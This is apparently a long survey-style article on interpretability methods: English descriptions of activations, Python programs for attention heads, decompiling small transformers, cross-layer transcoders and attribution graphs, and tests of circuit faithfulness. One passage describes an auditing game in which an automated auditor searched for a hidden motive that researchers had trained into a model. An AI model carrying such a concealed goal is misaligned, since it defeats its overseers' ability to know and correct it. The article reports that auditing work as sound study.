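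However, the descriptions often contain false claims. For an activation from a passage about Korean historical records, the description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such errors became no rarer with training. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim generally hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but removing a false claim on a related subject hurt more than removing an unrelated one. A wrong title can apparently still point the reconstructor towards Korean history. To that extent the text does work like a code, because a sentence can help to rebuild the activation without being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for their themes, particularly those that recur over several tokens, and not trusting individual details.

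Replacement also requires that the model can run on what the reconstructor produces. We can't tell whether it can from the variance explained, because the later layers may depend on exactly the part that is missing. In one partial test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break suggested that it was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" with "house", and "carrots" with "cheese". They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's real activation. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd sentences.

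In this procedure, the model keeps its original activation and the text only adjusts it. The researchers also tried replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the edited text, which is much closer to what the replacement standard requires. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, an older model, when they used a layer where earlier work had located the planning. They suggest that in Opus the plan may matter more at another layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may not preserve it well enough.

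Even a perfect reconstruction would replace only the contents of the residual stream at one point, not the computation that produced them or the computation that uses them next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method currently gives no insight into the algorithms a model runs. The method can still be useful for auditing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a game in which an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the autoencoder's descriptions and in under 3 per cent with other tools alone.

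### Writing the computation as code

A program does not need a language model to interpret it, so it is a better candidate for replacing a component than a written description is. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, debated Charbel-Raphaël Segerie publicly in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (Segerie and Bushnaq, 2023). He says there that people will know they understand a language model's algorithms when they can write a decent language model in Python themselves, without training it.

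Bushnaq believes this is possible because neural networks do well on data they were not trained on. A polynomial with as many parameters as GPT-3 (175 billion), fitted to text from the internet, would amount to a lookup table and fail on anything new. GPT-3 doesn't, so Bushnaq infers that it must run an algorithm with a much shorter description than its list of weights. Segerie replied that much of what a model knows may have no short description. Chess players memorise endgames, and definitions of a human being, such as "featherless biped", run into counterexamples. He thought it would be easier to write a new system from scratch than to turn GPT-4 into readable code. Bushnaq accepted that models store many facts, but compared this part to a hard disk, which one can set aside while working out how the rest of the program decides what to look up.

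Bushnaq's argument supports a shorter description, but not necessarily one a person could read. A program a tenth as long as GPT-3's list of weights would still contain 17.5 billion numbers.

The clearest successes so far involve small or specialised pieces. Barez and colleagues trace current interpretability research back to the Circuits programme, which described vision networks as understandable algorithms that connect meaningful features. In 2021, researchers from that programme set the weights of a vision model's curve-detecting neurons by hand, using their account of how such neurons work. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others worked out how a small transformer does modular addition, in which the count starts again at 0 after *p* − 1, as the hours do on a clock. For each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b*, the network's score is roughly a sum of terms of this form, one for each of a few whole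 numbers *k*:

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

When *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or *p*, so the angle is a whole number of turns and every term has its maximum value of 1. Wrong answers give lower totals if *p* is prime and *k* is not a multiple of *p*. The network can combine separate waves for *a* and *b* into a wave for their sum using the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Any correct formula for modular addition would match the outputs of a network that adds perfectly, so the evidence for this formula has to come from finding the same waves inside the network. In the 2023 debate, Bushnaq said this was the only piece of reverse engineering he would concede was probably right.

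### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried to write programs for the attention heads of four real language models. They recorded each head's attention weights on simple children's stories, then showed Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest weights and asked for a Python function that takes only the text and returns the head's whole pattern of weights. After one round of corrections, they had a program for each of the 1,664 heads, at a total cost of about $150.

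A program's score is its overlap with the real pattern, calculated by adding up the smaller of the two weights for every pair of tokens and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. For example, if a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67 per cent. With the best available program for each head, the overlap averaged 69 per cent for the small version of GPT-2, 74 per cent for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79 per cent for a Llama model with about 3 billion. The library therefore contains good approximations, but in GPT-2 and TinyLlama the best program for a head was nearly always one that Claude had written for a different head.

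Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the heads whose patterns the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by as little as 16 per cent on average across the three models, which is an increase in loss of about 0.15. Performance on six question-answering benchmarks did not fall significantly until they had replaced 30 to 40 per cent of the heads.

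This is a much better result than Paulo and Belrose got from English descriptions, but the two experiments replace different things. The programs replace only an attention head's choice of where to copy information from. The model's own weights still determine what the head copies, and all the MLPs are unchanged. Some programs can also call spaCy, a library whose grammatical parsers are themselves trained models.

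Many of the heads that are easiest to replace also do very little. A large share of GPT-2's heads mostly attend to the first token of the text, whatever it is. On the benchmarks, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs until about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's had been deleted or replaced. The perplexity results are stronger evidence for the programs. In GPT-2 and the larger Llama model, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested, and in TinyLlama it did so after about the first quarter of the heads. Programs of the wrong type increased perplexity more than tenfold by the time 5 to 10 per cent of heads had been replaced, so the models depend on roughly the right attention pattern.

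### Decompiling a whole transformer

For very small models, researchers can now extract a program for the entire computation. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with up to four layers on tasks such as sorting numbers, copying strings and checking brackets. The extracted programs are written in RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. A program can select positions, average information over them, apply a function at each position and turn the result into scores for the next token.

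The researchers first translate the trained weights into such a program without simplifying them. If the model's rescaling steps can be replaced by a simpler linear operation, the program gives exactly the same outputs as the model. It is also unreadable, because every path through the layers gets its own variable and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. The researchers then remove whatever they can without changing the model's answers much, and try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations such as "find the same token". They count the program as a success if, on at least 90 per cent of inputs, it matches the model's predictions at every position that matters for the task.

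The method converted a four-layer model trained to find the most frequent character in a string into a program of 16,201,616 lines, then cut the program to three lines. The short program calculates each character's share of the string and uses these shares directly as scores. For a one-layer model trained on the same task, the method started with 56 lines and ended with an equivalent program.

The program for brackets nested up to four deep is nearly as short. It computes the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers so far. There is always exactly one start marker, so its proportion is also that of a single bracket, and the program can use it to tell how many brackets are open. It allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are. The models for nesting depths of 2 and 12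 gave opening and closing brackets unequal weights and needed more complicated versions of this program. A textbook solution would therefore have described the task correctly but not how those two models did it.

The method worked mainly on models that could handle longer inputs than those they were trained on. It decompiled models for all eight algorithmic tasks where models could do this, but for none of the other three tasks. Among the formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), it succeeded on nine of the fourteen whose models handled longer inputs, and on none of the other three. Huang and colleagues argue that a model that fails on longer inputs probably relies on tangled rules of thumb, so there is no short program to find. That is plausible, but the method can also fail for other reasons, since it failed on five languages whose models did handle longer inputs. For example,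 it could not decompile the model for a nesting depth of three because the model's rescaling steps could not be simplified.

With a 90 per cent match, the program can also disagree with the model on one input in ten. Some programs still contain functions that people can interpret only by looking at sample inputs and outputs. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. But their program for copying strings without repeated tokens uses the same steps as the induction heads found in real language models, which suggests that large models may contain short programs for particular tasks.

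## What does a trained, more readable replacement show?

Nobody has written a program that can replace the MLPs of a large language model, and English descriptions failed as a replacement even for one layer of a small model. Researchers who study large models have therefore settled for training a new component to imitate part of the model, which they design with pieces that are easier to read than the original's. They interpret these pieces only after training, by looking at what activates each one.

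The new component is usually a transcoder. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes using transcoders to trace circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Because a transcoder replaces the MLP, researchers can calculate from its weights how strongly one feature influences another. With sparse autoencoders, this influence passes through thousands of the MLP's neurons and changes with the input.

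### Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder

With one transcoder per layer, the same concept often appears as a separate feature in many successive layers, which makes circuits long. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method for Anthropic's models that merges such duplicates. Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. In the third layer, for example, the transcoder's imitation of the MLP output is

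*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁→₃ *a*₁ + *D*₂→₃ *a*₂ + *D*₃→₃ *a*₃

Here *a*₁ is the list of feature activations in layer 1, and the matrix *D*₁→₃ turns them into a contribution to layer 3. To get the activations, the transcoder multiplies the residual stream by another matrix and sets every result below a learned threshold to zero.

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = Σ ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c* · ‖*D*‖ · *a*)

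The first term sums the squared differences between the imitated and real MLP outputs over all layers. The second adds a penalty for each active feature, where *a* is the feature's activation and ‖*D*‖ is the length of the single vector formed by joining all the feature's output vectors. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the total penalty is close to a count of the active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The research model's largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and Haiku's largest had 30 million, of which an average of 235 were active.

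Replacing the outputs of all the MLPs with the transcoder's gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. The research model's replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence, so easy cases do not inflate this figure. Small errors in early layers compound because they change what later layers receive.

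A test of behavioural faithfulness checks whether the replacement model reproduces the original model's outputs. It does not test anyone's explanation of the features, because the replacement model runs on activations computed by trained weights, not on human labels. Even if the outputs matched perfectly, people would still have millions of features to describe.

### From a replacement model to a graph

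To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. At every layer and position, they record the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's imitation of it, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then produces exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the error terms would produce it even if the transcoder output only zeros.

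Freezing everything else makes the input to each feature a simple sum, in which each earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. The error terms have no incoming arrows, so the graph doesn't show where they come from. It does show what information attention moved between positions, but not why.

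Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the contributions and scales those entering each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the table of these scaled contributions, the total influence of one node on another over paths of any length is

*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The program keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 arrows.

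People then label the remaining features and group those that seem to play the same role. These groups can be loose. In the research model's graph for the Michael Jordan prompt, the "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" shows Haiku computing the last digit and the approximate size of the answer in parallel. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination of endings, which promotes answers ending in 5. Features for the rough sizes of the two numbers activate features for a sum of around 92. Together, the two paths favour 95.

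The researchers could check their labels unusually well because they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. Earlier, when they looked only at samples of ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as thinking the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 responded to any sum ending in 5.

The intermediate feature is there for a mathematical reason. Before the threshold, a feature that reads both numbers receives one amount that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. Its inputs for different sums must therefore satisfy

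input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)

If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature is then also active for a sum of 4 or 6. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so the model first has to detect particular combinations.

To test the graph, the researchers changed features in Haiku itself. Reversing the sign of the "ends in 6" features suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment is stronger evidence for the two separate paths than for any exact rule for how they combine.

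The features may not be the only good way to divide up this computation either. Other researchers have used waves like those in the modular addition network to describe how language models add. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features show essentially the same method, and that some of their less important periodic features may be artefacts.

### How much the graphs capture

The largest transcoders had an average reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent on the research model and 21.7 per cent on Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues also score whole graphs in two ways. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features and tokens instead of error terms. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

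If an explanation is a chain of three steps and an error term supplies 20 per cent of the input at each, its completeness score is 0.8, but its replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. In one example, the research model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The graphs can fail altogether on unusual text. When a request for malware contained scrambled words, nearly all the nodes on those words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused.

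These scores do not measure mechanistic faithfulness, whether the stand-in reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the model. To test this, the researchers switched off features in the research model one at a time and measured the effect on later features. The ranking of these effects correlated with the graphs' predictions at 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts (1 is perfect agreement). In a broader test, they made corresponding changes in the model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a directional similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

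Some of this agreement is nearly automatic. If the graph shows feature A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will almost certainly affect B as predicted, because the same fixed weights determine both the graph's arrow from A to B and the experimental result. The effects on C and on the model's answer are more informative. The researchers often had to push features well below zero to change an answer, and usually reported results for the layer where the effect was largest.

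Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give more weight to interventions that change the model's output. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the completion changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku identifies the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

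Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms even in those cases. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the estimate is better evidence of how often the method fails than of how well it works when it succeeds.

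### Results from other groups

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried to repeat the method on the small version of GPT-2. Its cross-layer transcoder had 589,824 features and matched the model's tokens 59 per cent of the time. Goodfire chose a task that earlier researchers had partly explained, completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible year. In the earlier account, certain neurons make years after the starting year more likely and years before it less likely.

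Goodfire found features that are active just before larger numbers. But the feature with the most influence on one of the likely answers promoted roughly the same late years whatever the starting year, including 1762 for a war that began in 1790. Goodfire could not explain why, though the feature may only make sense in combination with others. The replication therefore confirms that the method finds relevant features, but not that it recovers the known mechanism.

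How often a replacement agrees with the original model depends heavily on the test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same token as the original 98.7 per cent of the time, on prompts made for that study. Those prompts may be much easier to match than the filtered ones on which Anthropic reported 50 per cent agreement.

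Replacements in image models have had similarly mixed results. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes replacing all 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders, without error terms. The new pictures kept the overall composition and style but lost textures and small objects. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that replacing only the late layers of an image classifier did little damage, but replacing every layer for every part of the image made it perform worse. Cross-layer transcoders did about as well there as separate transcoders for each layer.

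### Right outputs by the wrong steps

A transcoder could match an MLP perfectly on its training data and still compute the result differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen in a one-layer network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. The network needs two neurons per number:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, until it made up about 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder now memorised this input, although the network processes it like any other. It learned an extra feature for this input alone and changed its ordinary features so that they were inactive on it.

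The sparsity penalty encourages this, because the repeated input needs three ordinary features but only one memorised feature. The replacement's output differs from the real network's when the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorised feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result in all three places. For (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). For (0.9, 1, 1) it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), but the real network would give (0.9, 1, 1).

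Olah proposes comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the real network's during training. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the real network, each output depends only on its own input, while the memorised feature makes all three outputs depend on all three inputs. Penalising the difference removed the memorised feature, although some ordinary features remained slightly distorted. A transcoder might learn to satisfy the penalty without becoming faithful, for example through features with large weights that are barely active. Olah thinks a perfect match may not be desirable if the model uses superposition, since overlapping features blur its Jacobian.

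Olah asks readers to treat the note as preliminary, and it includes no experiment on a language model. He also points out that imitating each layer separately limits how far the steps can diverge. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) has since compared Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, a transcoder scored about 0.3 in one late layer. Nearly all of this came from features that closely copied a single neuron, and the remaining features scored only about 0.05 by themselves. Superposition may explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that many features reproduce the MLP's output without following its computation.

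### Skipping the steps in between

A further problem with cross-layer transcoders is that their features can write to later layers and so can bypass what happens there. Ameisen and colleagues noticed this themselves when the research model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph hid this exchange because it collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer.

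*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the training objective rewards such shortcuts. Its main evidence is a tiny network whose makers set the weights by hand, so they knew the true steps. The network receives four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and decides whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences:

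*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1), *g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

One neuron in the second layer combines them:

answer = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

If both pairs differ, the sum is 2 and the answer is 1. Otherwise the answer is 0.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's result directly. In the real network, removing the second-layer neuron destroys the answer. Separate transcoders can't bypass the second layer this way, and they recovered the second step.

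The shortcut reduces the penalty because the penalty depends on the joint length of all the vectors a feature writes. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joint length is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. Where the penalty levels off, the reduction is even larger, because the single feature counts about once and the four separate features count about four times.

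The researchers found signs of the same bias in real models. In the small version of GPT-2, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. They also studied how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the separate transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs helped produce "sell". These features were active on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features and suggested pure memorisation.

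The verb features are probably real, since they work on other texts and affect the model's output. The cross-layer account of the licence may be wrong, but this is less certain because nobody knows the true computation. The two kinds of transcoder also came from different projects, so the ability to write across layers may not be the only cause of the difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski found preliminary evidence in two other cross-layer transcoders that features that wrote more to later layers resembled the model's neurons less.

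One critic replied that a single layer could compute the toy network's function, so it may not matter if the transcoder also uses one layer. The researchers answered that the transcoder is supposed to show how this particular network solved the task. Another critic cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on numbers other than 1 and −1. That would be a good test for someone who wants to predict behaviour, but it could not settle whether the transcoder follows the same steps as the network, because two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every input.

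The most direct remedy would be to penalise what a feature writes to each layer separately, so that writing to four layers incurs four times the penalty. Another would be to let features write only to the next few layers. The researchers had tested neither when they proposed them. Someone who tried the separate penalties on a Qwen 3 model reported that the distribution of active features across layers changed little.

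### Tracing circuits in the model's own neurons

Researchers can avoid the question of whether a replacement is faithful by tracing circuits through the original neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this in Llama 3.1 8B. It estimates each neuron's influence using a simplified version of the model, with attention patterns and other nonlinear steps frozen, but tests the resulting circuits in the original model.

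The main task was choosing verbs that agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb when all the other MLP neurons were set to their average activations. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP's output instead of the activations inside it. Circuits need to be about 100 times larger when they are built from the output.

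Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment. They found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into groups much like those in Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the activations changed the answer in the expected way. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

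But neurons are not always easy to read. One neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders and neurons overlap more than researchers had assumed. In the later layers of most transcoders they examined, features that closely match a single neuron account for about half or more of all feature activations. They also trained transcoders twice from different random starting points. When the transcoders had a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both runs, close to the layer's neuron count of 20,480 (counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately). Nearly half of these recurring features matched a neuron, and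 in the smaller transcoders, most did.

They then built a replacement from only the most active neurons and a trained linear correction. This replacement reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. Low reconstruction error therefore does not reliably show that a replacement has captured what affects the model's behaviour.

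But transcoders did capture some things that single neurons did not. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but harder at lower activations. For about 76 per cent of 1,500 common two-word phrases, a transcoder feature activated most strongly on the phrase, while almost none of the phrases had such a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far, if at all, the original model represents such features.

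## When does a circuit fully explain a behaviour?

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for Llama to choose the right verb. But a circuit that is enough for a behaviour can leave out parts the model also uses, or include parts that contribute nothing. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) turned these concerns into three criteria: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They applied the criteria to a circuit in GPT-2 small that is now the most studied circuit in any language model.

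### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. (Logits are the scores a model converts into probabilities.) The average difference across 100,000 sentences was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

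Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At the second "John", several heads detect that this name has appeared before. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where "name mover" heads copy whichever name they attend to. The information makes the name movers attend little to "John", so they copy "Mary". The circuit also includes two heads that lower the correct name's score and some backup heads that take over if the name movers are switched off.

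The heads that carry the information could be passing on which name was repeated, or where it first occurred. To find out, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' activations with ones from altered sentences, which changed one signal without the other. The resulting logit difference was roughly

2.31*P* + 0.99*T*

Here *P* is 1 if the signal about position is correct and −1 if it points to the other name's position. *T* is 1 if the signal about the name is correct, 0 if it is about an unrelated name, and −1 if it is about the other name. GPT-2 therefore relies more on the repeated name's position than on the name itself. Someone who knew only that the model ignores repeated names would not have predicted this.

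### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing the activation of every head outside it with an average. They took the averages from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These averages keep what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but remove information about which name it should be.

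Let *F*(*M*) be the average logit difference of the whole model, *F*(*C*) that of the circuit alone, and *C* ∖ *K* the circuit without a set of heads *K*. The criteria are then:

- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| is small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head *v* in the circuit, there is some set *K* of other heads in it for which |*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| is large.

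The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's, so it achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same components are removed from both. If a model had a backup route to the answer, a circuit without that route could still be perfectly faithful. But removing the main route from both would make the circuit fail while the model kept working.

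A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues first removed random sets of heads, then whole groups with the same function, and the circuit and the model stayed close. They then searched for the largest gap between the two by adding heads to the removed set, *K*, one at a time. For some sets the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's normal logit difference. (The faithfulness figure is also 87 per cent, by coincidence.) The sets with the largest gaps mixed heads with different functions, and the researchers could not say what their circuit was missing.

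The minimality test let the researchers choose *K* to bring out each head's contribution. For example, after they removed three of the four heads that steer the name movers away from "John", removing the fourth lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing each head changed the circuit's logit difference by at least 1 per cent of the model's normal value, though some heads barely exceeded that.

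A simpler circuit with half as many heads shows why faithfulness is not enough. It left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score, yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, but the two did about equally badly under the adversarial search.

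The circuit also leaves all the MLPs running without explaining them. When Wang and colleagues switched off every MLP after the first layer, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name. Their account still helped them find inputs that make the model fail. Since the circuit depends on detecting repetition, they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well, and GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time. With an extra sentence about "John" instead, it did so only 0.4 per cent of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

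### The same circuit with a different score

The 87 per cent figure depends on how the researchers switched off the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven earlier studies, finds that no two used the same procedure, and rescores the indirect-object circuit in several ways.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions in the sentence, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 per cent, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. This is worrying because ablating connections matches the original hypothesis better than ablating heads. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues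 ignored the specified positions. They also fell when the team used activations from individual sentences instead of averages, although this second drop was not statistically significant for connections.

A circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing by the model's result. Suppose that on two prompts the model's logit differences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 500 per cent, which average to 288. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores, and that on some prompts the circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent. When a circuit matches the model on average, this may therefore be partly because its errors on different prompts cancel out.

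Some choices about how to test a circuit have a right answer. For example, researchers should ablate connections if their hypothesis is about connections. Other choices change what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because its weights come directly from a program. It calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection gives an attention head information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero removes the information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. But it doesn't count if researchers instead replace it with its value from another input, because the two values are the same and nothing changes.

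Earlier researchers used the first definition to judge three automatic methods for finding circuits, all of which used the second kind of ablation, and concluded that the methods had failed to find the full circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both and applied the methods to connections, all three found the circuit perfectly. Similarly, for the indirect-object task, a circuit tested by ablating to zero must explain how the model works out that it should produce a name at all, which researchers take for granted when they use the original study's averages.

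### Statistical tests

A faithfulness score also doesn't say how good is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the score with three strict tests:

- **Equivalence** asks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. The test allows the circuit to win between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.
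- **Independence** asks whether removing the circuit removes everything relevant to the task. If it does, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be statistically unrelated to how well the whole model does on it.
- **Minimality** asks whether every connection matters. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, assume that it is useless, and measure the effect of removing one of its connections. A connection in the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than this.

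Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from transformers built from programs. The others were the indirect-object circuit, an induction circuit, a circuit that completes variable names in code documentation (docstrings), and the "greater-than" circuit for choosing plausible years. Goodfire later used the greater-than task in its replication.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
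|---|---|---|---|
| Two built from programs | passes | passes | passes |
| Induction | fails | passes | passes |
| Docstring | fails | fails | passes |
| Indirect object | fails | fails | fails |
| Greater-than | fails | fails | fails |

The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, both from GPT-2, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

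Different testing methods may explain why this seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that every head in their circuit mattered. They tested heads, and could first remove other heads to make each one's contribution visible. Shi and colleagues tested each connection with the rest of the circuit in place. A connection that matters only after something else fails would look necessary under the first method but not the second.

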